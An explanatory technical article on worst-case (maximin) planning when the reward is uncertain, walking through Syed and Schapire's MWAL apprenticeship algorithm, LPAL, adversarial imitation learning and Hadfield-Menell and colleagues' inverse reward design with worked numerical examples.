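# Planning for the worst plausible reward in apprenticeship learning and inverse reward design

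## Rewards, policies and the worst-case rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, the agent, chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer normally supplies the reward function, the formula that assigns a number to each situation. Designers get these formulas wrong, and for some tasks nobody can write one down, so the agent has to work from indirect evidence about what people want, such as an expert's demonstrations or a formula that the designer tried out in only a few settings. Such evidence usually fits more than one reward function. Maximin planning, or worst-case planning, is a rule for choosing a behaviour when the evidence leaves this ambiguity. For each available behaviour, the agent finds the lowest score across all the reward functions that remain plausible, then chooses the behaviour whose lowest score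 is highest.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applied the rule to learning from demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used it to steer a simulated robot around lava that its designer had forgotten to penalise. Both systems use the same small amount of mathematics.

### Policies, features and weights

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task that unfolds step by step. It consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. For a delivery robot, the state might be its square on a map, and the actions might be moves to neighbouring squares. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

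A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. It can include chance, such as "turn left with probability 0.3". A policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ so that later rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the standard result that when the reward function is known and there are finitely many states and actions, some best policy needs neither memory nor chance. Part of that result fails when the reward is uncertain.

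Writing a separate reward for every state is hopeless in a large task, so designers usually describe states by features, which are measurable properties. In the driving example of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one feature records whether the car has just collided with another and a second whether it is in the middle lane. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, and $w$ is a list of reward weights saying how much each feature adds or takes away, then the reward is the weighted sum $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy $\pi$ follows in two lines:

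$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \phi(s_0) + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\, w \cdot \phi(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

$$= w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\, \phi(s_1) + \gamma^2 \phi(s_2) + \dots\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The weights $w$ are the same at every step and on every run, so they can be taken outside the expectation. This leaves the policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$, which are the expected totals of each feature under the policy, with later steps discounted. The designer's wishes determine $w$, but $\mu(\pi)$ depends only on the policy and the layout of the world. An agent can therefore compute $\mu(\pi)$ once and score the policy under any number of candidate weightings by multiplication.

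All this assumes that some weighting of the chosen features comes close to the true reward, which is the reward function that expresses what the designer or expert wants. The agent does not observe the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if a robot's features were the red, green and blue values of the ground, probably no weighted sum of them would represent the right preferences among grass, dirt and lava.

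### Learning from an expert who never states the reward

Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down the reward function for driving well. It would have to specify exact trade-offs between following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, distance from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. People instead teach a young driver by showing them how to drive. In apprenticeship learning, an agent similarly learns a task from an expert's demonstration. Blindly copying the expert's movements would fail on a motorway, where the traffic is different every time, so many systems try to infer the reward function behind the expert's behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning.

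Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, because a large set of reward functions can make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The expert keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random either back to the same state or to one of two others. The demonstrations fit a reward for the first state, but they also fit a reward for one of the other two, which the expert reaches through the first. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that they even fit a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal.

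Ambiguity about the reward may do little damage while the agent stays in the expert's environment, because the expert's behaviour scores well under every candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids choosing among the candidates there by matching the expert's feature expectations, which guarantees nearly the expert's score under every weighting of bounded size. The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes, for example when an agent that has only seen the expert drive on dry roads has to drive on ice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that reward functions fitting the expert's behaviour equally well can favour different behaviour in a new environment.

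The usual response is to pick one reward function that fits and plan as though it were the true one. In a second paper from the same year, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli object that this approach gives no reason why a policy that is good for an arbitrary candidate should be good for the true reward. They add that it gives no estimate of how bad the result might be, so nobody can tell whether the policy is safe to deploy.

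### The reward set and the maximin formula

The agent can instead keep every reward function it considers plausible. These functions form the reward set, and each piece of evidence constrains it. In the partial-identifiability paper, the statement "this expert is optimal" leaves exactly those reward functions under which no policy beats the expert's. The weaker statement "this expert is within 5 points of optimal" leaves more. If a person prefers one recorded run to another, the set keeps every reward function under which the preferred run scores at least as high. Combining statements leaves only the reward functions that satisfy all of them, so more evidence can shrink the reward set but never enlarge it.

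The set of plausible rewards can also come from other sources. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) let a user state upper and lower bounds directly. In *ROIL*, a method for learning from recorded demonstrations, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) begin with every weighting whose entries' absolute values sum to at most 1. Some limit on size is necessary because doubling a reward function doubles all its values without changing any decision, so without a limit the worst case could be made as bad as one likes. The choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary, though, and Lazzati and Metelli object that it is unclear what bias comes from picking one bounded set over another.

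With $W$ standing for the set of plausible weightings, maximin planning solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The inner minimum gives each policy's lowest score over the weightings in $W$, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that score is highest. This can be pictured as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function in the set that gives the policy its lowest score. The agent's expected score is guaranteed to be no lower than the maximin value if the true reward is in the set, but this guarantee does not hold if the true reward lies outside it.

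For a finite list of candidate rewards, the calculation is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the unknowns are a number $t$ and the discounted amount of time the policy spends on each action in each state. The program makes $t$ as large as possible while requiring the policy to score at least $t$ under every reward on the list. The program is linear because the policy's score under each reward is linear in those amounts of time.

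Under the worst-case rule, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary with a single known reward. Grand-Clément's example has one state and two actions. Under the first reward function, only the first action earns a reward, of 1 point per step, and under the second, only the second action does. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero in the worst case. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its action at each step averages half a point per step under either reward function.

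### Why the average reward hides the uncertainty

An agent sometimes has more than a set. If it starts with prior probabilities over reward functions and updates them on the evidence, it ends up with a posterior, the probabilities assigned to each reward function after taking the evidence into account. The obvious plan is then to maximise expected reward under the posterior. Because a policy's value is linear in the weights, this amounts to something very simple:

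$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[w \cdot \mu(\pi)\right] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The left side is the policy's score averaged over all the plausible weightings, and the right side is its score under the average weighting. Ramachandran and Amir prove a general version, without features, that the policy that loses least on average is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. They welcome the result because it replaces a difficult search with an ordinary planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see it as a drawback, because an agent that plans this way behaves exactly as if it were certain the average is correct, ignoring the uncertainty they had worked to give it.

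### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut or a detour. Its reward depends on two features, the time saved and whether the route crosses a strip of unfamiliar ground. The shortcut has feature expectations (10, 1) and the detour (4, 0). Under reward A the strip is harmless, so the weights are (1, 0). Under reward B crossing it is a disaster, so the weights are (1, −30). The robot assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

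| Policy | Score under A | Score under B | Expected score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 24 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The shortcut has the higher expected reward, 7 against 4. The average weighting, (1, −3), gives the same two scores, so a robot certain that crossing the strip loses 3 points would choose the same route as this robot, which faces a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Maximin picks the detour because its lowest score is 4, against −20 for the shortcut. Mixing the two routes at random would not help here, since any chance of taking the shortcut pulls the lowest score below 4.

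The last column uses regret, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would under a given reward function. If A is true, the best policy earns 10, so the detour has a regret of 6 and the shortcut has none. If B is true, the best policy earns 4, and the shortcut's regret is 24. Another rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier trace this criterion to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Here it favours the detour over the shortcut, as maximin does, but the two rules can favour different policies in other cases.

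If the probabilities are trustworthy, the detour gives up 3 points of expected reward, and an agent maximizing expected reward would switch to it only if the probability of A fell below 0.8. Maximin picks the detour whatever the probabilities, as long as B is in the reward set, so its choice depends heavily on which reward functions are included. An agent that builds its set by drawing ten reward functions at random from this posterior would miss B about 35% of the time and take the shortcut. Maximin also doesn't account for how much the choice loses under the other reward functions. If the detour scored −19 under both A and B, maximin would still prefer it, giving up 29 points under A to gain one point under B.

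One argument for the worst-case rule is that repetition does not average out this risk the way it does with dice, because the fact the robot is unsure about stays the same from one delivery to the next. Over a hundred deliveries, with no discounting or learning, the shortcut earns either 1,000 points or −2,000, and the detour earns 400. The probabilities may also be guesses, or there may be none. Lazzati and Metelli say they plan against the worst case because they know only that the true reward is somewhere in the set. Other rules fall between the average and the worst case, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the score over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

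The table also relies on a score of zero meaning the same thing under A and B. Choosing by expected reward does not depend on this, but maximin does, so it needs a reference point whose score is set to zero under every reward function.

Conservatism here means giving up expected reward to avoid behaviour that scores badly under some plausible reward function. Evaluating any conservative system means measuring both the loss that caution prevents and the reward it gives up. For the robot, caution prevents a loss of 24 if B is true and gives up 6 if A is true. An experiment in which the unfamiliar ground is always lava can measure only the loss prevented. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their risk-averse robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, so measuring the reward given up requires test worlds where the unfamiliar thing is harmless or good.

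## Syed and Schapire's apprentice that plays against the worst reward weighting

In Abbeel and Ng's projection method, the apprentice starts with an arbitrary policy and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It uses the differences as reward weights, so a feature gets a positive weight if the expert collects more of it and a negative weight if the expert collects less. Mixing in the best policy for those weights moves the apprentice's feature expectations toward the expert's. The apprentice chooses the proportion that brings them closest, then repeats the process until the remaining distance is at most a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

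To follow a mixed policy, the apprentice draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are therefore the average of its members' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy.

The guarantee that the apprentice will score within $\varepsilon$ of the expert also means that it can't score much better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng taught their apprentice five driving styles with two minutes of demonstration each, and one style, "nasty", was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator's collision feature came to 0.117 and the apprentice's to 0.133. This is the right result if the demonstrator wants collisions, but if the demonstrator is just a poor driver, the apprentice has learned to drive poorly too. Syed and Schapire set out to let the apprentice do better than the expert.

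### A game over the reward weights

Syed and Schapire also require the designer to know whether each feature is good or bad. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. To discourage collisions, for instance, the designer uses a feature that is high when the car is not touching another car. The reward weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire require them to sum to one. The apprentice still does not know how much each feature matters relative to the others.

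They treat the unknown weights as the move of an opponent. The apprentice picks a mixed policy $\psi$, which is a lottery over deterministic policies, and the opponent picks the weights $w$. The payoff is the apprentice's margin over the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \left[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right]$$

Here $\mu_E$ denotes the expert's feature expectations. The apprentice maximizes the margin and the opponent minimizes it, so this is a zero-sum game with value $v^*$. The only term not in the plain maximin formula is the expert's score. It serves as the reference point, so the expert's own margin is zero under every weighting.

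The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. The margin under any weighting is a weighted average of the margins on the separate features, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

The value of this game is never negative because the apprentice can always copy the expert and get a margin of zero, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. The 2007 proof needs a longer argument because its apprentice may only use lotteries over deterministic policies, whereas the expert may act randomly. It relies on John von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the value of a zero-sum game is the same whichever player commits first, as long as both may use lotteries. (The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they are themselves a lottery over features.) If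 the opponent commits first, the apprentice faces an ordinary planning problem with a known reward. Some deterministic policy is optimal for that problem, so the apprentice can do at least as well as the expert whatever weighting the opponent chooses. By the theorem, the apprentice can also secure a margin of at least zero when it commits first.

### How a lottery can beat both of its policies

Take a task with two features and three available policies, one of them the expert's.

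| Policy | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Margin on feature 1 | Margin on feature 2 | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Even lottery over A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

An apprentice limited to a single policy should copy the expert, because A and B can each score 0.2 below the expert. An even lottery over A and B collects 0.6 of each feature on average, and since the weights sum to one, it beats the expert by exactly 0.1 under every weighting. The apprentice cannot guarantee a larger margin, because if the opponent weights the features equally, A and B both score 0.6 against the expert's 0.5, and no mixture of the three policies wins by more than 0.1.

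The lottery works because A and B do badly under different weightings, and because the opponent must choose the weights knowing the odds of the draw but not its outcome. An opponent who could see the outcome would again limit the apprentice to −0.2.

The guarantee applies to the average score over draws. If only the second feature matters, a run that draws A scores 0.3, below the expert's 0.5, while a run that draws B scores 0.9. An apprentice that draws a new policy for each run will average 0.6 over many runs, but one that draws once and keeps that policy may score 0.3 every time. Syed's *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010) adds that when the policies in a lottery differ a lot, the resulting behaviour is hard even to describe. At least one policy in the lottery must meet the guarantee by itself, but the apprentice cannot tell which one without knowing the weights.

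Syed and colleagues partly remedy this by proving that every such lottery has an equivalent policy that randomises at each step instead of once at the start. To build it, they average the discounted time that the policies in the lottery spend on each action in each state. In each state, the new policy then chooses actions in proportion to those averages. It has the same expected score as the lottery under every weighting.

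### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Writing out the whole game is out of the question for most tasks. With 100 states and 4 actions there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or more than $10^{60}$. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Schapire that solves very large games approximately without listing all the moves. They call their version MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. It runs as follows:

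1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded runs.
2. Give all $k$ features equal weight.
3. Find the best policy for the current weights, using any standard planning method.
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations and compare them with the expert's, feature by feature.
5. Shrink the weight of each feature, most of all where the policy beat the expert by the most, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
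6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for $T$ rounds, then return a lottery that gives each of the $T$ policies the same chance.

In step 5, the algorithm multiplies the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{G_i}$, where

$$G_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)\left(\mu_i - \mu_{E,i}\right) + 2}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{2 \ln k / T}}.$$

The first formula only rescales the margin on feature $i$ to between 0 and 1. Because $\beta$ is below 1, a larger margin means a smaller weight in the next round. The weights therefore shift towards the features where the apprentice is doing badly, as the opponent would choose, and the next policy has to do better on them.

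In the two-feature example, the weights start equal and A and B tie. If the apprentice takes A first, the algorithm cuts the first feature's weight more than the second's, which makes B the best policy in round two. B's margins are A's in reverse, so the second cut makes the weights equal again. The apprentice keeps alternating between A and B, and after any even number of rounds the result is the even lottery.

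Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

$$V(\psi) \ \ge\ V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

provided that

$$T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2\left(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)\right)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \frac{2}{\left(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)\right)^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the number of recorded runs and $\varepsilon'$ is a third of whatever remains of $\varepsilon$ after subtracting the approximation errors. This bound is one-sided. The apprentice cannot do much worse than the expert, and nothing stops it from doing much better.

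The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's method grows with $k \ln k$. Going from 3 features to 1,000 multiplies the first by about 6 and the second by about 2,100. But even with only 3 features, the theorem requires about 4,450 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$, there are no approximation errors and the allowed shortfall is 1 point (the features can add up to at most 10 points). It also requires about 8,600 recorded runs to hold with 95% probability. Both numbers are probably much larger than necessary, given that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice learned each driving style from a single recording.

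The bound also loosens if no weighting of the features reproduces the true reward exactly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in each state's reward can add 0.2 to the shortfall, because errors accumulate over the run.

Everything so far assumes that the apprentice knows how its actions change the state. For when it does not, Syed and Schapire sketch an extension that is pessimistic about transitions as well as rewards. The apprentice estimates transition probabilities from the expert's runs and treats any action that the expert rarely took in a given state as leading to a "dead state", so it has no reason to take those actions.

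A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single linear program called LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning). The opponent's best move always puts all the weight on one feature, so the program only has to check $k$ cases. It finds the largest number $B$ such that some policy beats the expert by at least $B$ on every feature. It has the same form as Grand-Clément's program for a finite list of rewards, with the expert's score subtracted in each constraint. In their timing tests on a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's, and MWAL took 2,321 seconds.

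### The driving simulator

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against the projection method in a small simulator in which the apprentice drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. It has three features:

- a collision feature, worth 0 in contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise;
- an off-road feature, worth 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise;
- a speed feature, worth 1/2, 3/4 or 1 at the slow, medium and fast speeds.

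The "fast" expert drives at top speed and doesn't care about collisions, while the "bad" expert drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road. MWAL can also run without an expert, by setting the expert's feature expectations to zero, and it then maximises its lowest absolute score.

| Demonstration | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
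| Fast expert | Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts' rates exactly. MWAL did better than both experts. Its apprentice had no collisions, even though the bad expert it learned from had two a second.

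In the simulator, the apprentice that learns from the fast expert still crashes every two seconds, although the same algorithm drives without crashing when it has no expert to watch. Syed explains that the apprentice doesn't slow down because all the weight might be on speed, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. An apprentice that must do at least as well as its expert under every weighting therefore has to match whatever the expert does to excess.

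The fast expert also has the highest possible score for speed and for staying on the road. No apprentice can beat it on those features, so the value of this game is zero, and copying the expert would have solved the game equally well. The drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions per second is an improvement, but the worst-case rule did not require it.

### Safe slow driving and safe medium driving tie

Syed and Schapire say that when there is no expert, the best policy for the worst-case reward is to drive as fast as possible without risking a collision or leaving the road. The published feature values show that other policies are equally good. In the table below, $p$ is the share of time a fast driver spends in contact with other cars.

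| Policy | Speed | Collision | Off-road | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, slow | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Safe, medium | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fast, some collisions | 1 | (1 − p)/2 | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

Each entry is an average per step, and discounting multiplies every entry by the same factor. The opponent can limit a safe driver to 1/2 at either slow or medium speed by putting all the weight on collisions. So the worst-case rule explains why the apprentice doesn't drive fast, but it gives no reason to prefer medium to slow.

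MWAL picks medium speed because its updates shrink weights but never bring them to zero. Speed therefore always has some weight when the apprentice looks for the best policy, so safe medium driving always scores higher than safe slow driving. Syed's thesis links this to a stricter rule, under which an agent first makes its lowest score as high as possible, then its second lowest, and so on. That rule also picks medium speed, but Syed's proof that MWAL converges to such a policy requires the features to end up at different levels, and here the collision and off-road features both end up at 1/2.

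The bad expert breaks the tie because it happens to drive slowly. A safe, slow apprentice therefore has a margin of zero on speed, while a safe, medium-speed one is ahead on all three features.

The tie also contradicts a claim by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, notes from a course taught by Gokul Swamy. They write that any solution of the game must lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot improve under one reward without doing worse under another. The fast expert's own policy solves its game but is not on the frontier, because MWAL found a policy with the same speed and fewer collisions.

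Ties have practical consequences, because a linear program may return any of the tied policies. Syed compared MWAL and LPAL on three experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The value of the game is zero in all three cases, and a policy that merely matches the expert counts as a solution. Syed then scored the learned policies on 10,000 random weightings:

| Expert's strength | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
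|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Uniformly random weights that sum to one could not average more than about 6.7 on these features, so Syed must have scaled the random weights differently. The ranking is therefore more informative than the figures. MWAL came first every time, though it has the same theoretical guarantee as LPAL. Syed suspects that the stricter rule explains the difference. A later comparison sets LPAL against softer rules that also use the average reward.

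The scale of the features also matters. Syed asks whether the apprentice would drive faster if the speed feature were in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that rescaling a feature can change the worst-case policy. Suppose the simulator's collision and off-road features were worth 1, instead of 1/2, when the car avoids collisions and stays on the road. With no expert, safe medium-speed driving would then have a lowest score of 3/4, from the speed feature. A fast driver who stays on the road but touches other cars 5% of the time would have a lowest score of 0.95 and would rank higher. The crash-free result therefore depends on the designers' choice of 1/2.

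### Knowing which features are good

The improvement over the expert comes from knowing the signs of the features. Syed and Schapire consider a designer who isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, and so supplies both the feature and its negative. If the apprentice beats the expert by 0.1 on the feature, it loses by 0.1 on the negative, and the opponent will put all the weight on the negative. A difference from the expert in either direction therefore counts against the apprentice.

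With every feature doubled in this way, the even lottery over A and B has margins of +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, so its worst case falls from +0.1 to −0.1. The best worst-case margin is now zero, and the apprentice can reach it only by matching the expert on every feature, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

The designer can also leave open whether a single feature is good or bad. Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the expert on that feature but can still improve on the others. If the feature were collisions, the apprentice would have to reproduce the fast expert's collision score. The expert's behavior is therefore the fallback for any feature on which the designer has no opinion.

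Where the designer has an opinion on whether a feature is good or bad, the apprentice follows it over the demonstration. Syed and colleagues describe the extra margin $v^*$ as insurance against bad experts, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a bad expert from one who wants something unusual. Given Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" demonstrator and the simulator's features, it would treat the demonstrator as a bad driver. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the true reward lies outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies. The driving experiment does not test this, because all three signs were right. It also does not test what happens when the designers omit a hazard, because the three features covered everything that mattered on that highway.

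### Adversarial imitation learning

Later work kept the game but mostly dropped the assumption that the signs of the reward weights are known. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, express Abbeel and Ng's method, MWAL and LPAL as one problem, minimising the apprentice's largest shortfall against the expert over a class of possible rewards. The methods differ in which rewards they allow and how they search. Earlier methods had to solve a full planning problem, often once per round. Ho and colleagues instead find the worst reward for the current policy, adjust the policy slightly to do better under it, and repeat. This let them train neural-network policies on control tasks with more than 600 continuous observations.

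Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published the same year, replaces the weighted sum of features with a much richer family of rewards. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the apprentice's. The discriminator's output becomes the apprentice's reward, so the apprentice improves by producing behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

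Small mistakes can compound when an apprentice copies the expert's action in each recorded situation, which is one reason to play the game instead. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a copying apprentice makes a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and ends up in a state the expert never visited. The recordings don't show how to get back, so the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. An apprentice that solves the game to within $\varepsilon$ per step has tried its policy in the environment, and its loss grows only in proportion to the length.

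The approach is still in use. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through two imitation methods, MWAL and GAIL, and the algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) alternates between updating the policy and updating an adversarial reward, much as MWAL does. But a discriminator such as GAIL's does not separate good features from bad ones. It detects any difference from the expert, including an improvement, so an apprentice that it cannot distinguish from the expert at all behaves like the expert and gets the same score.

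## How inverse reward design infers what the designer meant

MWAL relies on a designer who lists every feature that matters and knows which ones are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who forgets a feature. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She thinks only of dirt and grass when she writes the reward function, so it doesn't account for the lava the robot later encounters.

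"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, much as it would treat a demonstration. How far the robot should trust this evidence depends on the environment she wrote the function for. The function had to handle grass well there, so the robot can learn something from it about what she wants on grass. A function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't tell whether she would want that penalty.

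### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues formulated Alice's task in 2010 as the reward design problem. It has four parts: the true reward, a model of the world without rewards, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of what the agent will do given each proxy. The designer has to pick a proxy whose resulting behaviour scores well under the true reward. Singh and colleagues asked which proxy is best for an agent with limited abilities, whereas in the 2017 work the designer has limited abilities.

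In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer the true reward from the proxy that Alice wrote. It knows the training world, the proxies available to her and how she expected it to behave. It also needs a set of candidate true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can differ from the set of proxies. For instance, Alice might only be able to write formulas about dirt and grass, while the robot also considers rewards that penalise lava.

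### How likely Alice is to write a given proxy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in training, as scored by the true reward. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals that the robot is expected to collect when it follows the proxy $\tilde w$ in the training world $\tilde M$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right),$$

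where $w^*$ stands for the true weights and $\beta$ measures Alice's skill. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks a proxy at random. If it is very large, she almost always picks one of the best. In between, a proxy is $e^\beta$ times as likely as another whose behaviour scores one point lower. The value of $\beta$ means something only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the true weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

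Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over candidate weightings $w$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_{v} \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v\right)$$

The sum runs over every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, and $\phi_v$ is what the robot would collect in training under $v$. With a continuous range of proxies, the sum becomes an integral. This normalising constant changes with $w$, so the robot can't ignore it, as Bayesian calculations often can. It measures how well Alice's options would have done if $w$ were the true reward, so the robot can use it to judge whether her choice was a good one by that standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all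 would have said so.

The constant also stops the robot from favouring weightings just because they give every run a high reward. If a weighting adds 100 points to every run, the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$ grow by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. The inference therefore needs no reference point, but maximin planning with its results does.

### An example with no lava in training

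Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, each step subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. The robot considers two possible true weights for grass, 0 and −1, and three for lava, −10, 0 and +10. It starts by treating the possible values of each weight as equally likely and the two weights as independent.

| Route | Steps | Grass squares | Lava squares | Score if grass is 0 | Score if grass is −1 |
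|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | 6 | 4 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Along the dirt | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Alice could have chosen any of the same six combinations for her proxy. She writes −1 for grass and 0 for lava, which sends the robot along the dirt. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes the robot always takes the best route under its proxy. Three of the six proxies then lead it across the grass and three along the dirt.

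With $\beta = 1$, the probability that Alice writes this proxy is

$$\frac{e^{-8}}{3e^{-8} + 3e^{-10}} \approx 0.294 \ \text{ if grass is } {-1}, \qquad \frac{e^{-8}}{3e^{-8} + 3e^{-6}} \approx 0.040 \ \text{ if grass is } 0.$$

The numerators are equal because the dirt route crosses no grass, so the whole difference comes from the normalising constant. If Alice didn't mind grass, she passed up proxies that would have earned her 2 more points. The probability that she dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to 88%. It would be 99.8% with $\beta = 3$ and stay at 50% with $\beta = 0$.

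The lava weight doesn't affect these calculations because neither route crosses lava. The possible weights of −10, 0 and +10 each keep their probability of one third, so their average is still zero. A robot maximising expected reward would therefore cross lava as readily as one that took the proxy literally. A worst-case planner would plan for a weight of −10 and go round the lava.

The posterior depends on Alice's proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training. If she had deliberately written −10 for lava, the robot would have reached the same posterior and ignored her warning. This is a drawback when designers do think ahead.

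### Two ways to approximate the constant

In a realistic task, $\tilde Z(w)$ has a term for every formula Alice might have written, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave. Statisticians call such posteriors doubly intractable because the likelihood contains a sum that is hard to compute, in addition to the usual sum over candidates.

One approximation samples a limited number of alternative proxies, plans with each in the training world, and records the feature totals, which the robot can reuse for every candidate $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add a term for the best behaviour under $w$ itself. (Their printed formula omits the exponential from this term, apparently by mistake.) The example suggests why. If all the sampled proxies sent the robot along the dirt, Alice's choice would look equally sensible whether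 or not she minded grass, and the robot would learn nothing from it. The extra term adds the missing grass route to the comparison.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over possible runs, or trajectories $\xi$:

$$Z(w) = \left(\sum_{\xi} \exp\left(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\right)\right)^{\beta}$$

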